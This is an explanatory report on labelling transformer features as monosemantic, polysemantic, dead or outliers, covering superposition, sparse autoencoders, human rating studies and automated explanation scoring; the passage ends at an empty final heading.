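# Measuring how many features in a transformer layer have a single meaning

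## Features, layers and the four labels

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of such networks, often begin by taking one layer and labelling each of its units by how it behaves. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing, polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, an outlier if it behaves abnormally, and dead if it never responds. The proportion of units with each label matters because the harder the units are to interpret, the harder it is to understand an explanation of the model in terms of them.

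### Tokens, layers and neurons

A transformer handles text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the list works as a running total that all the layers share. Its name is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer on the stream h as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

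h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention (Attn) carries information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position by itself, and it contains the neurons:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Each row of the weight table W₁ belongs to one neuron. For each token, the neuron multiplies every number in the stream by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant from b₁. The function σ then turns this total into the neuron's activation on that token. In the original transformer σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and constant −4, its total on a token whose stream is (3, 1) is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so its activation is 1. On (1, 1) the total is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron fires when its activation is above zero. Some smoother functions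 give slightly negative values for inactive neurons, so the exact meaning of "fires" depends a little on the model. W₂ then converts all the activations into an update to the stream.

It makes more sense to look for meaning in neurons than in the individual numbers of the residual stream, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special axes of the layer. The residual stream has no special axes, since an engineer could rotate them all and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a space with special axes has a privileged basis. They argue that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in such a space, and add that even there meanings need not line up with neurons.

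### Why one neuron can carry several meanings

Individual neurons often don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Researchers who study superposition call such a property a feature, but "feature" is also the usual word for the unit that a researcher labels. This report uses "true feature" for the property.

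Suppose a layer has two neurons and three true features to represent, and that it uses these patterns of activation:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- HTTP requests: (0, 1)
- academic citations: (0.7, 0.7)

All three features fit, but a researcher who looks only at the first neuron sees it fire on Korean text and on citations, and calls it polysemantic. The second neuron looks polysemantic too. Sharing neurons can also make features hard to tell apart. If Korean text and an HTTP request occur at the same token, the activations are (1, 1), which looks like a strong citation. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

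This ambiguity is tolerable because the features are sparse, meaning that each true feature is absent most of the time. If each of the three is present on 1 token in 100, independently of the others, Korean text and an HTTP request coincide on 1 token in 10,000. A later layer that treats equal activity in both neurons as a citation is then right about 99 times in 100. If each feature were present on half of all tokens, that layer would be wrong one time in three.

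Elhage and colleagues observed this trade in small networks. They gave a network two dimensions to store five true features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real layers have far more room, because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

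Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. A polysemantic neuron does not prove it, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and its input has one of four equally common properties, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly after A and is otherwise left with three equally likely tokens, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model is always left with two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing here is in superposition. "Polysemantic" therefore describes what a unit responds to without explaining why.

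### Sparse autoencoders

If meanings lie along combinations of neurons, researchers can try to find the combinations and label those instead. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the list of activations on one token and b is a constant. The directions d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary, each one a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons. The number fᵢ(x) says how strongly direction i is present on this token, and the encoder computes it:

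fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

The SAE's encoder computes each output fᵢ as an MLP neuron would: it multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero. Each output fᵢ and its direction dᵢ together form one SAE feature, which some papers call a latent.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the fᵢ(x). The penalty enforces sparsity. If the dictionary for the two-neuron layer contains all three patterns, the activations (0.7, 0.7) have two exact descriptions, "0.7 of Korean plus 0.7 of HTTP" and "1 of citation". The fᵢ(x) sum to 1.4 in the first and 1 in the second, so the penalty favours the citation. It also favours the citation at (1, 1), where the input actually contains Korean text and an HTTP request together, so an SAE, like the model, relies on such coincidences being rare. Some later designs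 drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time. Because an SAE feature can point in any direction, the method also works on the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status.

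The SAE training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not those features make sense to a person. Somebody has to check that separately, so SAE features need labels as much as neurons do. From here on, "feature" means either an SAE feature or a neuron.

### Four labels, two kinds of evidence

The labels dead and outlier describe a feature's activity. A feature is dead if it never fires on the text used to test it, and an outlier if its activation statistics lie far outside those of its layer, for instance because it fires on a large share of all tokens. A program can assign both labels from a table of activations without reading the text. Monosemantic and polysemantic are judgements about meaning. A feature is monosemantic if the text on which it fires has one describable property in common, and polysemantic if that text has two or more unrelated ones. Zhang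 and Wang (2026) make the same distinction in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, where they list "no dead units" and monosemanticity as separate requirements for a good dictionary. They measure the first by firing frequency and the second by having a language model describe each feature and then testing the description.

Since the labels answer different questions, they can overlap, and a researcher who wants each feature to get exactly one needs an order of decision. This one works:

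| Step | Question | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the feature fire at all? | Activation counts | If not, dead |
| 2 | Does it fire abnormally often or strongly for its layer? | Activation counts and strengths | If so, outlier |
| 3 | Does one description cover its firings? | The text on which it fires | If so, monosemantic; if it takes two or more unrelated descriptions, polysemantic |

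The check for dead features has to come before step 3, because a dead feature never fires and so there is no text to read. Putting outliers before meaning is more of a convention. When a feature fires nearly everywhere, a reader has few silent passages to compare with the ones where it fires. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of 205 hand-picked SAE features, similarly left out those that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of the data because the results could be hard to interpret. An outlier may still have a meaning, though. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that SAE features which fire very often serve functional roles in the model's computation. Some of them might well pass step 3 if tested, and a careful study would record both labels.

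Step 3 is the subjective step. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is faceted, because the three share a meaning (cutlery), while one that fires on dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper concedes that this distinction is subjective, since nobody has defined what it is to share a meaning. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the model's behaviour for both concepts. Reading examples cannot establish this. Some features also fire on text that a reader cannot fit to either one description or several. None of the four labels covers these features, and counting them as polysemantic hides the difference between a feature with two meanings and one the reader cannot interpret.

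The order of the decisions also affects the interpretability rate, the share of features with one clear meaning. In an invented example, a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 200 are dead and 30 are outliers, and a reader finds 539 of the other 770 monosemantic. The rate can correctly be reported as 70% of the features that reached step 3, 67% of those that fire at all, or 54% of the dictionary.

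Published studies rarely apply all four labels, and they differ in which ones they use. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 30 live features per layer at random and judged each one interpretable or not, so their average of 80% for GPT-2 Small excludes dead features. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) sorts neurons as dead, n-gram (responding to particular short token sequences) or positional (responding to a token's place in the text), and finds more than 70% dead in some layers of a model with 66 billion parameters. The number of dead features also depends on the cut-off used. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found no dead features in its SAE, but more than half fired with a frequency below 1 in 10,000, and many of those would count as dead under a looser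 definition. Rates from such studies can't be compared without knowing which features each study excluded.

### An exact measure, where the true features are known

In one setting monosemanticity has an exact definition. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built small networks and generated the input themselves from 512 true features, squeezed at random into 64 numbers. In the main task the network had to recover the 512 originals. Because the authors had made the features, they could switch on one at a time, at full strength with all the others off, and record each neuron's response. Their score for a neuron is

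r = (largest response to any one true feature) ÷ (sum of all its positive responses)

The sum ignores negative responses, and a tiny constant (10⁻¹⁰) in the denominator prevents division by zero. The first neuron of the Korean-and-citations layer responds 1, 0 and 0.7 to the three true features, so r = 1 ÷ 1.7, or 0.59. A neuron with responses 0.9, 0 and −0.2 scores 1. One that responds equally to all 512 features scores 1 ÷ 512, about 0.002, and a dead neuron scores 0. A low score can therefore mean that a neuron has many meanings or none, so activation counts have to be checked first here as well.

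Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if r exceeds 0.999. This is strict, since a neuron that responds 0.9 to one feature and 0.01 to a second scores 0.989 and fails. They say the threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1, so the choice is less of a concern. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 true features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. Other networks, trained at lower learning rates (smaller adjustments per training step), had many polysemantic neurons and reached the same loss. At least in this toy setting, then, a network's performance doesn't indicate how many of its neurons have a single meaning.

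### Why real models offer no such check

Computing r for a neuron in a language model requires the list of true features, which nobody has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call this a key obstacle to improving SAEs, so they built an artificial substitute with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 true features, some common and most rare. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, a respectable figure, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On a real model, the researchers could have measured the variation explained but not the share of true features recovered.

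A list would not be enough either, because the ratio requires inputs with exactly one true feature present, and text does not provide them. Zhang and Wang give the example of "Socrates" in the syllogism about mortality, where the token is at once a name, a capitalised word, the subject of a premise and a variable in an argument. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) formally define a monosemantic neuron in a language model as one that fires only on inputs that share one concept. But their definition assumes that each input belongs to just one concept, and "Socrates" belongs to at least four. They also say it is unclear whether a ground truth for monosemanticity exists.

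That doubt stems from the difficulty of defining a true feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The first includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second excludes anything a model has learned that people have not discovered. They leaned towards the third, though they admit it is slightly circular. Nobody can apply it to a given model without training a much bigger one.

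The true features of a model trained on real text are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They describe a feature and test whether the description predicts when it fires on new text. Zhang and Wang point out that the result depends on how finely one divides concepts, which text is used, and who or what writes and judges the description. Synthetic models have known features, but they can't be used to validate this method. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, automated interpretation needs real natural-language text, and the artificial activations don't come from any.

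## Human labelling: what raters see and how they decide

Without a list of true features, the most direct evidence that a feature has a single meaning is a person's reading of the text on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no measure of interpretability more than human judgement. The value of that judgement depends on which text the rater sees and the standard for deciding that a feature has a single meaning.

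### The rating task

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provides a simple example of the task. It tested whether people would find neurons easier to interpret in a model using SoLU, an activation function intended to give each meaning its own neuron. SoLU multiplies each neuron's total by its share of the layer, which is e raised to that total, divided by the sum of these exponentials across the layer. Neurons with large totals suppress the rest, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A meaning spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to an activation of ¼ on each.

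For each neuron, the rating went like this:

1. The rater, one of three authors, opened a page of about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long and containing tokens on which the neuron fires strongly.
2. The page marked the firings in shades of red according to their strength, so that the rater could skim for a common theme.
3. The rater spent 1 to 2 minutes looking for a rule.
4. If a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, the rater marked the neuron interpretable, and otherwise not interpretable. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples.

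Since "not interpretable" also covers neurons that the rater couldn't make sense of, these results do not give the share of polysemantic neurons.

The raters examined 60 ordinary neurons and 60 SoLU neurons at each of five model sizes, from 1 layer to 64. SoLU models also contain an extra rescaling step, so the raters examined another 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had this step but not SoLU, for a total of 660. The neurons appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one came from.

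In the models of 1 to 40 layers, raters marked about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%. The model with only the rescaling step fell about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. Elhage and colleagues did not know why SoLU helped less in the largest model. One of their guesses was that its neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. If so, some of the neurons that raters did not mark interpretable do have a single meaning, and the time limit partly explains the low rate.

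The three raters did not apply the same standard. One marked about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two about 40%, while all three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. All three therefore rated SoLU neurons interpretable more often, but the difference was about 40 percentage points for the first rater and about 20 for the other two. When the authors discussed this after unblinding the data, they found that the first rater had a higher bar and was less willing to ignore small activations.

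The paper acknowledges that a quick yes establishes little. It contrasts its test with earlier work on a handful of curve-detecting neurons in an image model, where researchers used seven lines of evidence across two papers to confirm one interpretation.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to the SoLU paper that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because the strongest examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would correlate with having one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it.

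The first neuron in the previous section's two-neuron layer has an activation of 1 on Korean text and 0.7 on academic citations. Its 20 strongest examples are all Korean, and citations appear only among the weaker activations, so a rater who sees only the top 20 will mark the neuron interpretable. If superposition is common in real models, neurons like this one are common too.

SoLU is especially exposed to this bias because it pushes strong activations, the ones the raters looked at, towards a single meaning. "Softmax Linear Units" also suggests that the rescaling step may let the model recover other features from the small activations that SoLU leaves behind. The rise from 35% to 60% may therefore overstate how much polysemanticity SoLU removed.

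The choice of text can mislead raters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They found patterns in more than 80% of the sets that activated a neuron or direction most strongly, but the pattern often changed dramatically when the sentences came from a different dataset. The same thing happened just as often with random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit of the model, or that the theme would hold on other text.

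The annotators also found patterns in 14% of sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. The paper attributes this to topics that recur in the datasets. The 14% figure gives a rough idea of how often a rater will see a theme when there is no neuron behaviour to explain.

### Sampling the whole activation spectrum

Bricken and colleagues designed their human rating to avoid the weakness of relying on top examples. They divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly across them. For the Korean-and-citations neuron, citations would fall in the eighth interval from the bottom, so the rater would see them. Equal intervals also keep the many very weak activations from dominating the sample.

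One of the authors did the rating, without knowing whether a given unit was a neuron or an SAE feature. The rater first formed an interpretation from all the intervals together, using both the text and the next tokens that the unit makes more likely. The rater then scored each interval separately against that interpretation:

| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
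| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted next tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether their effect sizes are clearly separate from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits to separate. A unit that responds perfectly to one property but promotes tokens that make no sense can score at most 11. The rubric therefore measures more than monosemanticity.

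The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 SAE features and neurons. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Bricken and colleagues considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this cut-off very subjective. The medians are so far apart that the exact cut-off does not matter, but all the scores come from one rater, who had helped to write the rubric.

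Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones, even for SAE features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that an SAE direction may lie at a slight angle to the direction it should have found. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes noise near zero as a common problem and links it to interference from the many other active features. Raters who count every weak activation will reject features whose only fault is noise, but raters who ignore weak activations will accept the Korean-and-citations neuron. None of these published rubrics settles which weak activations to count, and the strict SoLU rater's example shows that this choice can greatly affect the result.

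### Comparing SAE designs by hand

Two studies from 2024 used human raters to compare kinds of SAE. One, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, tested their gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is present separately from estimating its strength. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Raters saw the features in random order, without being told which SAE or layer each came from. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether there was an explanation for the feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples".

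Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average than ordinary ones, with no counted as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2. A difference this small could well be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the authors conclude only that gated features are at least comparable. They also found that raters differed from one another on Gemma-7B (p = 0.03), with weaker evidence of this on Pythia-2.8B (p = 0.13). They take this to show that a significant part of the labelling is subjective.

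In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead asked five raters whether a feature was "mostly monosemantic". The raters saw examples from the full activation spectrum and again answered yes, maybe or no. The study covered 81 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, one for each combination of three designs, three layers, three places within each layer and three levels of sparsity. Each rater judged one feature per SAE, giving 405 ratings. The three designs received similar ratings.

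Human labels are most reliable for comparing groups, which is what both studies were designed to do. If the same blinded raters judge both groups, a rater who is too strict or too generous affects both alike. An absolute rate, however, shifts with the raters' strictness. It also depends on whether the researcher counts each "maybe" as half a yes, counts it as a no, or excludes it.

Ratings also depend on which features the raters are given. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8. The 30 with the largest estimated effect on a subject-verb agreement task averaged 62.3, and the 30 most important for a task about biographies averaged 81.5. Features picked for their importance seem easier to interpret, so a rate for a whole layer needs a random sample. According to the paper, the selection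 of annotators also "certainly influenced our results".

### How often raters agree

Few of these studies show whether two people would give the same feature the same label. In the gated SAE study, each feature had a single rater. In Kissane and colleagues' study, two raters inspected every feature together, looking at its top 20 examples and the tokens it promotes. Joint inspection may catch mistakes, but it produces only one label per feature, so it doesn't measure how often raters disagree.

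In the BERT study, two annotators independently labelled each set. They disagreed about whether a neuron was meaningful in 8% of cases, and about whether a random direction was meaningful in 18%. Raw percentages are hard to interpret when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, two raters who each say yes to 90% of features at random will agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

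κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two random raters would score 0.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, report kappas for two researchers experienced with SAEs. Working separately, they judged explanations of 40 features from Gemma-2-2B. Each explanation connected the text that activates a feature with the tokens it promotes, such as cat-related words leading to "cute" and "lovely". On whether an explanation was good enough to pass, kappa was 0.826. When the two instead had to classify the relation between input and output, they agreed on 70.0% of features, for a kappa of 0.576. (Chance alone would have given about 29%.)

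Experts agreed well on whether a finished explanation was plausible, but much less on which category a feature belonged to. Labelling a feature monosemantic or polysemantic is closer to the second task, and the rater usually has to find the explanation as well, so it would be a mistake to apply the 0.826 figure to such labels.

Other recent studies compare people with language models instead of with each other. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators wrote explanations for 30 SAE features and used them to predict activations. Their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The match rate is not corrected for chance, so the correlation is probably the safer guide to how well people and the model agreed about individual features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models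 rate sets of generated images for 100 random features of an image model. The people and the models gave the highest scores to the same method of generating images. Raters can agree on how methods rank even if they disagree about many individual features.

### Tests with a known answer

Raters can agree and still be wrong. Researchers can test for this by giving raters examples whose right answers were set in advance. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, using neurons from image models and participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

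Participants saw 20 image patches that strongly activate a neuron and said whether the patches contained one theme, two, three or more, or none. Each question came with a control. On average, half the controls showed patches from one neuron with an especially clear theme (correct answer "one"), and the rest mixed patches from two such neurons (correct answer "two"). Someone guessing at random would get a quarter of the controls right.

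The researchers discarded every set of answers with less than 72% of the controls correct, which removed 23 of 108. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and knew they would not be paid if they guessed at random, but roughly a fifth of the ratings still came from people who could not reliably tell one theme from two, or did not try. Dreyer and colleagues note that workers on the platform tend to hurry through surveys. In a separate test, participants who had passed a similar filter picked the odd one out of three groups of images 85.6% of the time, while an image model's comparison was right over 97% of the time.

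The controls are easier to judge than real neurons because both neurons in a mixture contribute their strongest and clearest examples, whereas a real neuron's second meaning may appear only at weak activations. The supposedly clean neurons were chosen by a computed clarity score, so it is an assumption that they are clean. For the real neurons, the analysis counts "no common theme" as halfway between monosemantic and polysemantic, which blurs a distinction the raters were careful to make. The method doesn't depend on images, though, so researchers could mix text snippets from two clean SAE features in the same way and measure how often their raters notice.

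Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often raters made errors on an even simpler question, whether a concept was present in an image. They took five image-model neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as lizards, and had nine Mechanical Turk workers judge each image. Compared with the dataset's own labels, the workers were wrong 13% of the time.

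When a concept is rare, an error rate of 13% makes most yeses wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard. A rater will correctly say yes to about 9 of them, but also to about 129 of the other 990, so only 6% of the yeses are right. If three raters all say yes to an image and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are right rises to 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues combine ratings this way, using Bayes' rule and an estimate of how common the concept is. They needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

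### Text the rater never sees

Even a careful rater can describe a neuron too broadly when shown only snippets in which it fires. Suppose a neuron fires only on the word "apple" in recipes. All 20 snippets contain "apple", so the rater writes "the word apple". The label monosemantic is correct, but the description is too broad because the neuron doesn't fire when "apple" refers to the company. Elhage and colleagues pointed out this risk in the SoLU study, where raters saw cases of the pattern without a firing only if they happened to be in the same snippet as a firing.

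*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) formalises the point. Showing raters only strongly activating inputs measures recall, the share of those inputs that the description covers, but not precision, the share of inputs matching the description on which the neuron fires. "The word apple" has perfect recall here but poor precision. A description as vague as "English text" might also have perfect recall, and an 80% rule alone would accept it. Sampling the whole activation spectrum does not measure precision either, because the neuron fires in every sampled example.

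Rejecting a feature that has a single meaning is a harder mistake to detect than accepting one that has several. Kissane and colleagues expected their raters to make both mistakes, accepting some polysemantic features and missing abstract ones that are hard to spot in a list of examples. A "no" means that the rater found no explanation in the time available, and more time or a better hypothesis might change that answer.

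Measuring precision requires ratings of text or images that may not activate the feature, which far outnumber those that do. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that checking one explanation against every image in their dataset would cost about $600, with three raters per image. They cut the cost of their whole study from a projected $108,000 to $720 by combining ratings as described above and by showing raters mainly the images most likely to affect the result.

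## Automated labelling by writing and scoring an explanation

At the SoLU raters' pace of one to two minutes per neuron, one person would need about 7,700 hours to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what a neuron responds to, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations. The neuron's explanation score was the accuracy of this prediction. The team published descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and most automated labelling has since followed the same approach.

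### The pipeline

1. **Collect.** A program runs the model over a large body of text and records where each feature fires. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens.
2. **Describe.** A language model called the explainer reads passages on which the feature fires and writes a description. Paulo and colleagues showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed.
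3. **Predict.** A second language model, the judge, receives the description and new passages without their activations, and predicts where the feature fires. The same model can play both roles.
4. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

In 2023 GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, but the gap has since mostly closed. When Paulo and colleagues compared explainers, descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person scored nearly the same on two of the three main tests described below. The person's descriptions scored highest on the third, simulation.

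The choice of passages in step 2 matters for the same reason as with human raters. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model and showed the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the top-activating texts are concise and specific but fit weaker activations poorly. Descriptions based on texts from the whole range of activations scored slightly higher on average, though some were too vague to be useful.

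### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues used **simulation**. The judge receives the description and a passage, and returns a predicted activation for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations:

simulation score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) ÷ √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Suppose a feature has activations (0, 0, 8, 0) on four tokens. A prediction of (0, 0, 5, 0) scores 1, because correlation ignores scale, while (0, 5, 5, 0) scores 0.58.

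Neurons fire rarely, so random passages contain few firings to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored each neuron on a mixture of its top passages and random ones. On this mixture, neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. The team then used a program to adjust directions in that layer to raise their scores, and the average rose to 0.718. This fits the idea that meanings lie along combinations of neurons, but it is weak evidence because the program was optimising the same score used to judge the result.

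Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token. It also tends to give broad descriptions higher scores, as the research group EleutherAI pointed out in 2024. EleutherAI proposed treating a description as a classifier that sorts passages by whether they activate the feature. This approach leads to two tests that take less compute.

In **detection**, the judge receives the description and a shuffled set of whole passages. It returns 1 for each passage in which it predicts the feature will fire and 0 for the rest.

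In **fuzzing**, each passage has some tokens marked. In some passages the feature fires on the marked tokens, and in others the wrong tokens are marked. The judge returns 1 if the marked tokens fit the description and 0 if they do not.

Both tests use the same formula:

score = correct answers ÷ all answers

If there are more passages of one kind than the other, this formula can give a high score to a judge that gives the same answer every time. EleutherAI's detection test had 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones, so a judge that always answered 1 would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers on activating passages with the share on non-activating ones. The same judge would score 50% on that measure.

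The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 in fuzzing, because the judge could easily tell whether a marked "is" fitted it, but only 0.43 in detection, because many sentences contain such verbs and the description does not specify which of them activate the feature. Another feature, described as firing on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation, where the judge had to pick the right part of each address.

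As a check, people rated on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. None of the three matches human judgement closely, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one. They estimated that the newer tests would cost less. For 100,000 features with 100 passages each, and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, detection would cost $588, fuzzing $676 and the cheaper form of simulation $3,600.

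### One feature, scored by detection

In an invented example, the explainer describes a feature as "names of musical instruments". The judge receives 10 passages on which the feature fires and 10 on which it doesn't. The judge misses two of the activating passages, where the feature fires weakly on "rehearsal" and "tuning", and wrongly predicts that the feature fires on a passage containing "drum up support".

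| | Judge says it fires | Judge says it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 8 | 2 |
| Feature is silent | 1 | 9 |

The judge is right on 17 of 20 passages, so the accuracy is 0.85. Its precision is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89, and its recall is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.84

On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a judge that marks every example as positive has an accuracy of 0.50 but an F1 of 0.67, so accuracy and F1 should be compared with different baselines.

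The even split also makes the precision look much better than it would be on ordinary text, where the feature rarely fires. If it fires on 1 passage in 1,000, the judge's 10% false-alarm rate would bring the precision below 1%. Precision on ordinary text therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and ten silent passages are far too few to measure that rate accurately.

### SAE features against neurons

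Paulo and colleagues ran these tests on more than 500 features. They tested each feature on 100 passages that activated it, 10 from each tenth of its activation spectrum, and 100 that did not. They also scored neurons from the same models, counting a neuron as firing only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. The table gives median scores.

| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
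| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The SAE features score highest by a wide margin in both models. In Llama, a neuron's description helps the judge barely more than a random description, and features of an untrained SAE score about the same as the neurons. The neurons' scores depend on how many neurons count as firing. When the 256 most active count instead of the 32 most active, the Gemma neurons' scores drop to 0.59 in fuzzing and 0.57 in detection.

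These figures support the claim that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. They do not show what share of either is monosemantic, because a median score of 0.74 could come from many fairly good descriptions or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones.

### Scores in current use

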